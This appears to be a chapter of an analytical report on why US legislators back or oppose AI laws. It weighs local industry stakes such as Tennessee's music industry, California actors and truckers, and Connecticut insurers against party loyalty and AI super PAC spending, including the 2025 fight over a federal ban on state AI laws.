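The music industry is important to Tennessee, though it employs a small share of the state's workers. The Tennessee Entertainment Commission's *Impact of the Creative Economy in Tennessee* (2025) counts 23,737 music jobs, the fifth most of any state and the most relative to the size of the workforce. About half of those jobs belong to independent artists, writers and performers, some of whom work outside music. The State of Tennessee's *PHOTOS* (2024), a statement on the signing, claims that the industry "supports" 61,617 jobs, which would still be only about 2% of the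 state's jobs. The industry is concentrated around Nashville, where the share of jobs in musical groups was 8.21 times the national share in December 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The industry was also well organized. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, held an advocacy day at the capitol on February 27, the same day House and Senate committees unanimously approved the bill. The singers Natalie Grant and Michael W. Smith were among the musicians who testified. About twenty industry groups backed the bill, including the Nashville Musicians Association and SAG-AFTRA, the national union of screen actors and broadcasters.

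The opponents were mostly national groups. A lawyer for the Motion Picture Association argued that the bill would discourage films and television shows about real people, Futurism reported. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that it could apply to people who had only shared a clip of a friend's comedy routine. Film and television production employs 6,160 people in Tennessee, about a quarter as many as music does. The bill passed the House 93–0 and the Senate 30–0, according to Cantrell (2024), in *JUST IN*.

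Both lead sponsors lived near Nashville. William Lamberth, the House sponsor, is from Portland, north of the city, and Jack Johnson, the Senate sponsor, is from Franklin, to the south. But Nashville Scene reported that the bill came from Governor Bill Lee, and Lamberth and Johnson were the majority leaders of their chambers. Majority leaders often carry a governor's bills, so the two might have sponsored it wherever they lived. The vote was unanimous, so it can't show whether legislators from the Nashville area were more likely to support the bill.

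The best evidence that local economic stakes matter comes from comparing states. Tennessee was the first to pass such a law, even though Denford and colleagues place it in a region where legislators propose few bills to protect individuals from AI. The state's music industry is an obvious explanation. Tennessee's Republican senator Marsha Blackburn later sponsored the amendment that removed the federal ban on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill.

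### Actors, truckers and health professionals

Elsewhere, the sponsors of similar bills often came from outside the places where the affected workers are concentrated.

| Bill | Lead sponsor's home | Main organized supporters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2602, on digital copies of performers | San Jose | SAG-AFTRA | Signed in 2024 |
| California AB 1836, on digital copies of dead performers | Orinda, near Oakland | SAG-AFTRA | Signed in 2024 |
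| California AB 316, on drivers in autonomous trucks | Winters, near Sacramento | Teamsters union | Passed the Senate 36–2; vetoed in 2023 |
| California SB 1120, on AI in health insurance decisions | Menlo Park | California Medical Association | Signed in 2024 |
| Illinois HB 1806, on AI in therapy | Deerfield, near Chicago | State chapter of the National Association of Social Workers | Signed in 2025 |

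California has more film and television production jobs than any other state, mostly around Los Angeles. Yet Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrats who wrote the two performers' laws, represent parts of the San Francisco Bay Area. Kalra's law voids contract terms that let a studio replace an actor's work with a digital copy if the contract doesn't describe the intended uses and the actor had no lawyer or union representation. Bauer-Kahan's requires the estate's consent to use a digital copy of a dead performer.

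Kalra had earlier chaired the Assembly's labor committee, and Bauer-Kahan chaired its privacy committee. Their committee work and union ties explain their sponsorship better than jobs in their districts do. Local stakes may still have made the bills easier to pass, since a legislator from Los Angeles would have had trouble justifying a vote against actors.

New York, which ranks second in film and television jobs, passed similar laws. According to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, one voids contracts that don't describe how a company will use a performer's digital copy, and another requires written consent before a company makes a digital copy of a fashion model.

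Truckers got less protection than actors did. AB 316 would have required a trained human operator in heavy autonomous trucks on California's public roads. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the Democrat who wrote it, represented a district that was mostly farmland and wine country, with no special concentration of trucking. California had about 200,000 heavy truck drivers, and several companies developing autonomous trucks were based in or near Silicon Valley. Only two senators voted no, so most senators from the technology districts didn't side with those companies in the roll call. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying existing law already let regulators oversee the trucks, and he vetoed another version in 2024.

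Texas has about as many heavy truck drivers as California but made the opposite choice. Texas law has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and the company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. The number of drivers therefore doesn't explain the difference. The Teamsters have more influence in California, but different parties also govern the two states, so this comparison can't separate the effect of union strength from that of party.

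Therapists work in nearly every district, so no legislator has an unusually large local stake in protecting them. Illinois's law, whose chief House sponsor was the suburban Democrat Bob Morgan, nevertheless protects their work directly. It bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating with clients as a therapist would, and requires a licensed professional to review any treatment plan AI writes. Utah's law protects clients but not therapists' jobs. According to Hayden, it lets mental health chatbots operate if they disclose that they are not human, label their advertisements and don't sell users' data.

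Illinois also treats therapists and their office staff differently. The law keeps AI out of the therapist's job. But after telling the patient and getting consent, a therapist may use AI to process insurance claims or transcribe sessions, both tasks that medical secretaries often do.

Laws on AI in health insurance typically bar insurers from denying care solely on an AI system's recommendation. They protect patients and doctors' authority more than jobs. Josh Becker, the Menlo Park senator who voted against the final version of California's first frontier-model bill, wrote the state's health insurance law, SB 1120. Charles Schwertner, an orthopedic surgeon, wrote a 2025 Texas law, and Julie Willoughby, a nurse, sponsored Arizona's. Schwertner's and Willoughby's professions are a more likely motive than their districts' economies, since other districts also have doctors and insured patients.

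### Connecticut's insurers

An industry can be highly exposed to AI and still oppose rules on it. Felten and colleagues found insurance among the most exposed industries, along with financial services, accounting and legal services. AI may let an insurer process claims with fewer people, which would help the company but threaten its clerks' jobs. A district with many insurance jobs therefore has companies and workers with opposing interests, and job counts alone don't show which group its legislator will respond to.

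Connecticut is a good place to look for the companies' influence because insurance is one of its main industries, especially around Hartford. In 2024 the state Senate passed SB 2, a broad consumer-protection AI bill by James Maroney, a Democrat from the coastal city of Milford. Insurers did not want a second set of rules, since they already answered to the state Insurance Department, which had issued its own guidance on AI. The bill accommodated them by providing that an insurer running an AI compliance program under the department's requirements would have counted as complying with the bill.

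The vote was 24–12 along party lines, so the Democrats who represented Hartford voted yes. The bill had already met the insurers' main concern, so those senators had little local reason to vote no. A study of the roll call would miss the insurers' influence, as it would miss the steel industry's influence on the federal ratepayer bill.

The bill died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, arguing that states should not regulate AI one at a time, so insurers probably did not decide the outcome. A milder version passed the Senate 32–4 in 2025 and also died in the House.

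### Organization or numbers?

If legislators protected workers in proportion to the number of jobs at risk, clerks would get the most protection. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6.1 million Americans work in occupations with high AI exposure and would struggle to find new jobs. Most are clerical or administrative workers, including 2.5 million office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, and 86% of the group are women. By comparison, SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, has about 160,000 members.

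Tennessee allows a comparison within one state. In 2024 it had 55,677 general office clerks and 62,215 heavy truck drivers, each more than twice the number of music jobs. The ELVIS Act protects everyone's voice, but clerks don't earn their living with their voices. A 2017 Tennessee law lets autonomous vehicles operate with nobody on board, the opposite of what the Teamsters sought in California.

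Clerks are also spread more evenly than musicians. Exposed workers with little capacity to adapt make up 3.9% of employment nationally and at most 6.9% in any metropolitan area, less than twice the average. Nashville's concentration of jobs in musical groups, by contrast, was more than eight times the national average. The places with the highest shares of vulnerable clerks are mostly college towns and state capitals, such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. Most legislators who work in those capitals represent other places.

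Clerks have been silent even though they are pessimistic about AI's effects on politics. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in four countries, found that managers and professionals who were more exposed to AI in their own jobs judged those effects less negatively. Among clerical workers, exposure made no clear difference. Their lack of organization is a more likely reason for the lack of bills than approval of AI, as Stigler's theory would predict.

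Clerks have won protection where they have a union. New York's law against using AI to displace state employees covers government office staff, who are among the most heavily unionized clerks in the country. The law doesn't cover clerks in private companies, who do much the same work. This fits the argument about organization well, but legislators can also restrict their own government more easily than they can restrict private employers.

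Union strength doesn't fully explain these outcomes, because both actors and truckers had strong unions in California and only the actors' bills became law. The actors' bills cost companies less, since the major studios had already agreed to similar terms in the 2023 contract that ended SAG-AFTRA's strike. The trucking bill would have kept companies from removing drivers, which was the main way their product saved money. A union may be able to get a bill through a friendly legislature and still lose when companies have a lot at stake and the governor worries that they will leave.

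Some occupations also fit into existing law more easily. Singers already had a legal right to their own likeness, which Tennessee could extend to the voice, and therapists already had licenses. Office clerks have neither, so protecting them means telling employers whom they may replace, which is a much more intrusive rule. Musicians and therapists needed less intrusive laws than clerks and were also better organized, and these cases are too few to separate the effects of these two advantages.

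Another objection is that these bills have little to do with any district's economy. SAG-AFTRA supported the laws in both Tennessee and California, so legislators may have been responding to a national campaign. Public sympathy may matter even more. Luke Bryan and other country stars attended the signing of the ELVIS Act, and few voters would defend a company that copies a singer's voice. Hayden counts 82 deepfake laws in 38 states, and most of those states have no large music or film industry. The ELVIS Act could partly reflect a dislike of AI imitations that is common across the country.

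The timing of these laws could help test this objection. If local stakes matter, states with many musicians or actors should have extended protection to voices and digital copies sooner than other states with the same governing party, even though most states passed deepfake laws at about the same time. Researchers could apply the same test to clerks by comparing states with strong public employee unions to states without them. If sponsors of limits on AI in government offices come mainly from the capital region and other places with many state workers, that would be much better evidence of a local stake than any of the unanimous votes.

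## Do party and campaign money outweigh local stakes?

Party has outweighed local stakes in most recorded votes where Republicans and Democrats disagreed about AI, but it did not decide the dispute over a federal ban on state AI laws. President Trump, House Republican leaders and much of the technology industry wanted the ban, but Congress had not passed one by December 2026, partly because of local stakes and partly because Republican governors wanted to keep their own powers. Nobody has shown that campaign money changed a legislator's vote on AI, and the industry's main political groups did not exist when Congress first voted on the ban.

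### How broadband money became a stake

In May 2025, the House voted 215–214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Every Democrat who voted opposed the bill and nearly every Republican supported it, but the Republicans were voting mainly on tax cuts. A study that used this roll call to measure support for the ban would count Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, as a supporter, although she said in June that she had not known about the ban when she voted for the bill and would have voted no if she had.

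In the Senate, the ban ran into the Byrd Rule, which keeps mainly non-budgetary provisions out of budget bills that need only a simple majority. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. States that wanted money from a $42 billion program to bring fast internet to underserved places would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

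Cruz later rewrote the condition to apply to a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the new wording still put the whole $42 billion at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

The House version had not threatened broadband money, so this local stake existed only because of a Senate rule. The stake also varied a lot between states. Texas had the largest grant, at $3.3 billion, or roughly $110 per resident, while West Virginia's $1.2 billion came to about $680 per resident. Cruz wrote the condition despite Texas's grant, which suggests that he did not expect the state to lose the money or that he cared more about the ban. Axios reported that other Republicans objected to putting the grants at risk, and that some thought their states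 already had valuable AI laws.

### Blackburn and Tennessee's musicians

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, gave the clearest local reason for opposing the ban. On the Senate floor she said that Congress had failed to pass laws on deepfakes and online privacy, and that states were protecting children and "our entertainers". Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers' voices from AI imitation, was one of the laws at risk.

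On the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, including those on child safety and deepfakes (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). It also included language meant to protect the ELVIS Act. Cruz agreed to change a national bill to suit Tennessee's music industry because he needed Blackburn's support, which is good evidence that a local stake influenced the text.

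Blackburn then abandoned the deal on Monday night and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban entirely. She said there were "problems with the language". The exemption should have satisfied her if musicians were her only concern, but she may have decided that the ELVIS Act was still in danger. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that critics thought even an exempted law might become unenforceable if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse and said Trump had called the agreement terrific.

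Blackburn also had a political reason to side with Tennessee's officials, since she announced a run for governor five weeks later. Bill Hagerty, the state's other Republican senator, represents the same musicians but did not lead the opposition, so the local industry alone can't explain her role.

She did not object to every federal override of state law. In 2026 she published her own proposal for a federal AI law, covering children's safety, platforms' liability and intellectual property. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, describes it as openly calling for one national standard. This is consistent with her being willing to give up state laws if a federal law protected the same people.

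Local stakes explain Cantwell's position less well. Microsoft and Amazon are among Washington State's largest employers, and the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for both companies, and for Google and Meta, were urging the Senate to pass the ban. Cantwell still led the opposition, praising state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars and holding a discussion with Blackburn and the attorneys general of their two states. All Democrats opposed the ban, so party predicts her position better than her state's employers do.

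Seventeen of the 27 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also opposed it, as did 40 state attorneys general. Arkansas has neither a large AI industry nor a music industry like Tennessee's. Governors and attorneys general in every state share an interest in keeping the power to write and enforce laws, which a count of local jobs would not measure.

### Why the 99–1 vote proves little

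After 4 a.m. on July 1, during a 27-hour session on amendments, the Senate voted to remove the ban. Cruz had withdrawn the compromise by then. Axios reported that he suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions, but Blackburn asked for a roll call. Cruz voted to remove the ban.

After the deal collapsed, voting no could not save the ban and would have put a senator on record against the governors. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. He opposed the whole budget bill and had announced two days earlier that he would not run again, so he had unusually little to fear from his party or his voters.

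Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. He had an interest in saying so, but the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the ban, also said the ban had looked hours earlier as though it might survive. If the compromise had come to a vote, many of the Republicans who voted to remove the ban might have voted to keep a version of it, even though their states' economies were the same. A researcher studying those senators would then have reached very different conclusions.

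The Senate then passed the budget bill 51–50, and the House accepted it 218–214. House Republicans who had voted for a bill with the ban in May voted for one without it in July. They plainly cared more about the rest of the bill, as did the Republicans who voted to repeal clean energy credits that helped their own districts.

Public statements made before June 30, while the ban still had a chance, would be better evidence than the roll call. A researcher could record which of the 53 Republican senators criticized the ban in that period, then compare them with the rest by broadband money per resident and by the AI laws their states already had. With so few senators and several overlapping explanations, the test could detect only a large effect.

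### Later attempts

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised after the vote to keep working for a federal override. Supporters have since tried several versions, and each put different local interests at risk.

| Version | State laws affected | Who stood to lose locally |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Tennessee's musicians; possibly places that wanted limits on data centers |
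| Cruz's Senate version, June 2025 | Most AI laws, in states that wanted broadband money | Rural areas waiting for fast internet |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Fewer laws, for five years | Rural areas; people whom other consumer laws protect |
| Trump's executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers "onerous" | Rural areas, again through broadband money |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Mainly residents of California, New York and Illinois |

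Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating language in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December. About a week later, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that threatened to withhold broadband money from some states.

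MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that this threat influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills that year, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the "onerous" laws. Virginia's broadband grant was nearly $1.5 billion. The Virginia case is the most direct sign that a local economic stake changed how state legislators handled AI bills, but it comes from one firm's account of one state. Legislators elsewhere faced the same threat, and the number of state AI bills kept rising.

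The June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan was much narrower. According to Roll Call, it would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would also have turned the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

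Only two of the draft's six sponsors came from those three states. The other four came from Massachusetts, Virginia, Florida and Indiana, where the draft put no frontier-model law at risk. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, represents Loudoun County, Virginia, but a ban limited to state rules on AI model development would not have stopped Virginia from regulating the county's data centers.

Trahan still faced pressure over the draft's override of state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on such laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but judged it harmful overall because of the override. Trahan's revised bill in December would not override stronger state laws. The advertisements may have influenced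 her, but by then Democrats had also won control of Congress and had less need to bargain with Republicans who wanted an override.

Party leaders have been more successful at keeping AI regulation off the floor than at passing a ban. In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). No bill had enough support to advance. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote, citing the short schedule and other priorities. Leaders' control of the schedule may be the most important way that party outweighs local stakes, but roll-call votes do not record it.

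The dispute between the administration and its critics has continued outside Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### How AI became a party issue

The parties did not start out with fixed positions on AI. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey of 129 state legislative offices, 65% of legislators said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about method. Two thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted looser oversight.

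Jacobson and colleagues argue that four features of a bill can make an AI issue partisan: how its sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it seems to belong to. They call the choice among policy areas *subsystem shopping*. A sponsor who presents facial recognition as a school privacy matter may win votes that the bill would not get if everyone saw it as a policing dispute.

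Their Illinois case shows the parties coming to disagree on one subject, the use of AI in hiring. In 2019 the legislature required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyze video interviews. A House committee approved the bill without debate or witnesses, and it passed with votes from both parties. Two years later, legislators proposed an amendment requiring employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants. Like the original law, the amendment carried no penalties, but some Republicans voted against it, and opponents called it a burden on small businesses. Illinois had much the same employers in both years, so local stakes can't explain the change.

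The researchers suspect that the early agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted light rules to head off stricter ones, and Democrats may have accepted them as a first step. The researchers also expect AI developers to lobby more effectively than in those years, when the arguments often came from users of AI tools, such as insurers.

The same reasoning helps explain why the federal ban divided Republicans. Supporters said it would help the country stay ahead of China and spare companies from fifty sets of rules, while opponents called it an attack on states' rights and children's safety. Both arguments appeal to Republicans, so party loyalty did not clearly favor either side, and Blackburn and the governors had more freedom to defend their states. A Republican would have had less freedom on a bill that fits an old party dispute, such as Colorado's on insurers.

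### Weighing voters, party and conviction

The economist Steven Levitt tried to put numbers on these influences in *How Do Senators Vote?* (1996). He treated a senator's voting record, as scored by a liberal advocacy group, as a weighted average:

Voting score = *a* × state's voters + *b* × senator's own supporters + *c* × national party line + (1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) × senator's ideology

Nobody can observe a senator's ideology directly. Levitt assumed that it stays constant over a career, so changes in a senator's record must come from changes in what voters, supporters or the party want. He used those changes to estimate *a*, *b* and *c*. The weights add up to 1, so the remainder is the weight on ideology.

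He found that voters' preferences had only about a quarter of the weight in senators' votes. The party line had some influence, but the senator's own ideology mattered most. This fits the trade votes, where ideology affected votes several times as much as local imports did. It also fits cases where senators from the same state disagree, such as the two Texas Republicans who split over chip subsidies.

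Levitt's method probably understates voters' influence, because any error in measuring what voters want makes senators look less responsive to them and more driven by ideology. His data also come from the 1970s and 1980s, and the parties have since become more disciplined, so the party line probably has more influence now. He studied senators' overall records, but a senator who ignores voters on most subjects may still defend a large local employer on a bill that affects it.

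Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi studied that kind of bill in *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis* (2010). They compared House votes on two 2008 measures, one to help homeowners avoid foreclosure and the other to rescue banks. The measures affected different interests, and the House voted on them separately.

Representatives whose constituents had seen a sharp rise in mortgage defaults were more likely to vote for the foreclosure bill, especially if they held competitive seats. Representatives responded more to defaults among voters of their own party. On the bank rescue, those who had received more campaign money from the financial industry were more likely to vote yes. Conservative members responded less to both constituents' defaults and campaign money.

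Local stakes and industry money therefore both predicted votes, and both effects were weaker among legislators with strong convictions. An AI bill could produce the same pattern if it had a visible local cost and a separate vote. But foreclosures appear in public records with an address, so a representative could easily learn how many there were in the district. No comparable record exists of the jobs that AI has eliminated in a district.

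### The super PACs of 2026

Much of the AI industry's campaign money goes through *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Groups on both sides also spent on state elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

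Two networks dominate campaign spending on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

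Both networks spent mostly in primaries. Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's frontier-model law, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used federal records to put the networks' total for the race at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million they spent on primaries. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not clearly gain a vote for its position, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

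In the general election, the industry avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Of these, Leading the Future spent the most on one in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who had said that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The money was not enough for Graham to win, but Democrats did well across the country that week, so the result doesn't show that the money or the data centers caused her loss.

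Party also affected where the money went. Before the election, Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted $18.5 million in pro-AI spending on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups skeptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. These totals apparently leave out the New York primary, since they include no spending by skeptics on the scale of Public First's for Bores. Including that primary would raise the Democratic share.

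Most of the donors are based in California, but they helped or attacked candidates in many states. District jobs therefore do little to explain who received the money. A super PAC can make a legislator from a state without AI companies pay attention to what those companies want. Micron similarly met with committee members, including some from places where it employs nobody.

Little is known about what the spending did to legislation. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But winning elections is only one purpose of a super PAC. If a legislator drops an AI bill for fear of hostile advertisements, the spending records don't show it, because the group never has to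 pay for them.

Lobbying is even harder to trace. Lobbyists' reports to Congress list the bills they worked on and the chambers they contacted, but not the members they met, so researchers cannot match a company's lobbying to particular votes.

### When money follows the vote

Even a strong correlation between contributions and votes may not mean that the money changed anything, because donors choose whom to support. Suppose 100 legislators vote on a federal ban on state AI laws, and 50 favor it and 50 oppose it regardless of contributions. An industry group gives money to 40 of the supporters and 10 of the opponents. Then 80% of recipients vote for the ban, compared with 20% of the others, a 60-point gap even though the money changed no votes.

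*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs spread small sums over races that their candidates were certain to win, both to reward loyalty and to improve their own win records. The largest, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. If the winners later voted with the industry, that would mostly reflect which candidates it had chosen to support, rather than the effect of its money.

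The bias can also run the other way. If a group gives mainly to undecided members, its recipients may vote for its position less often than its firm allies do, and the money will seem to have no effect even when it changed some votes. This may be one reason studies of contributions disagree. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed dozens of them in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) and found that in about three quarters of cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect on votes or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

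This problem is a little smaller for the 2008 bank rescue. Members had received most of their contributions before the crisis, when nobody had proposed a rescue, so donors could not have chosen them for their positions on it. The banks may still have favored members who already agreed with them on other financial laws.

Contributions can also hide the effect of a local stake, because companies often give to the members who represent their offices and factories. A study that includes both contributions and district jobs may overstate the effect of money, since those members might have sided with their local employers anyway. A study that omits contributions may instead overstate the effect of jobs.

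Researchers could use the timing of the AI super PACs to separate the effects of campaign money and local stakes. Leading the Future began in August 2025, a month after the Senate removed the federal ban, so no senator's position in June could have been a response to its spending. They could record what members said about the ban that summer, then check whether members the network later supported or attacked changed their positions more than colleagues from the same party with similar districts. The comparison would have to include members who defeated a candidate the network backed, because they learned that they could survive its spending. It would also need a new vote on the ban alone, which Congress has not held since Blackburn asked for a roll call.
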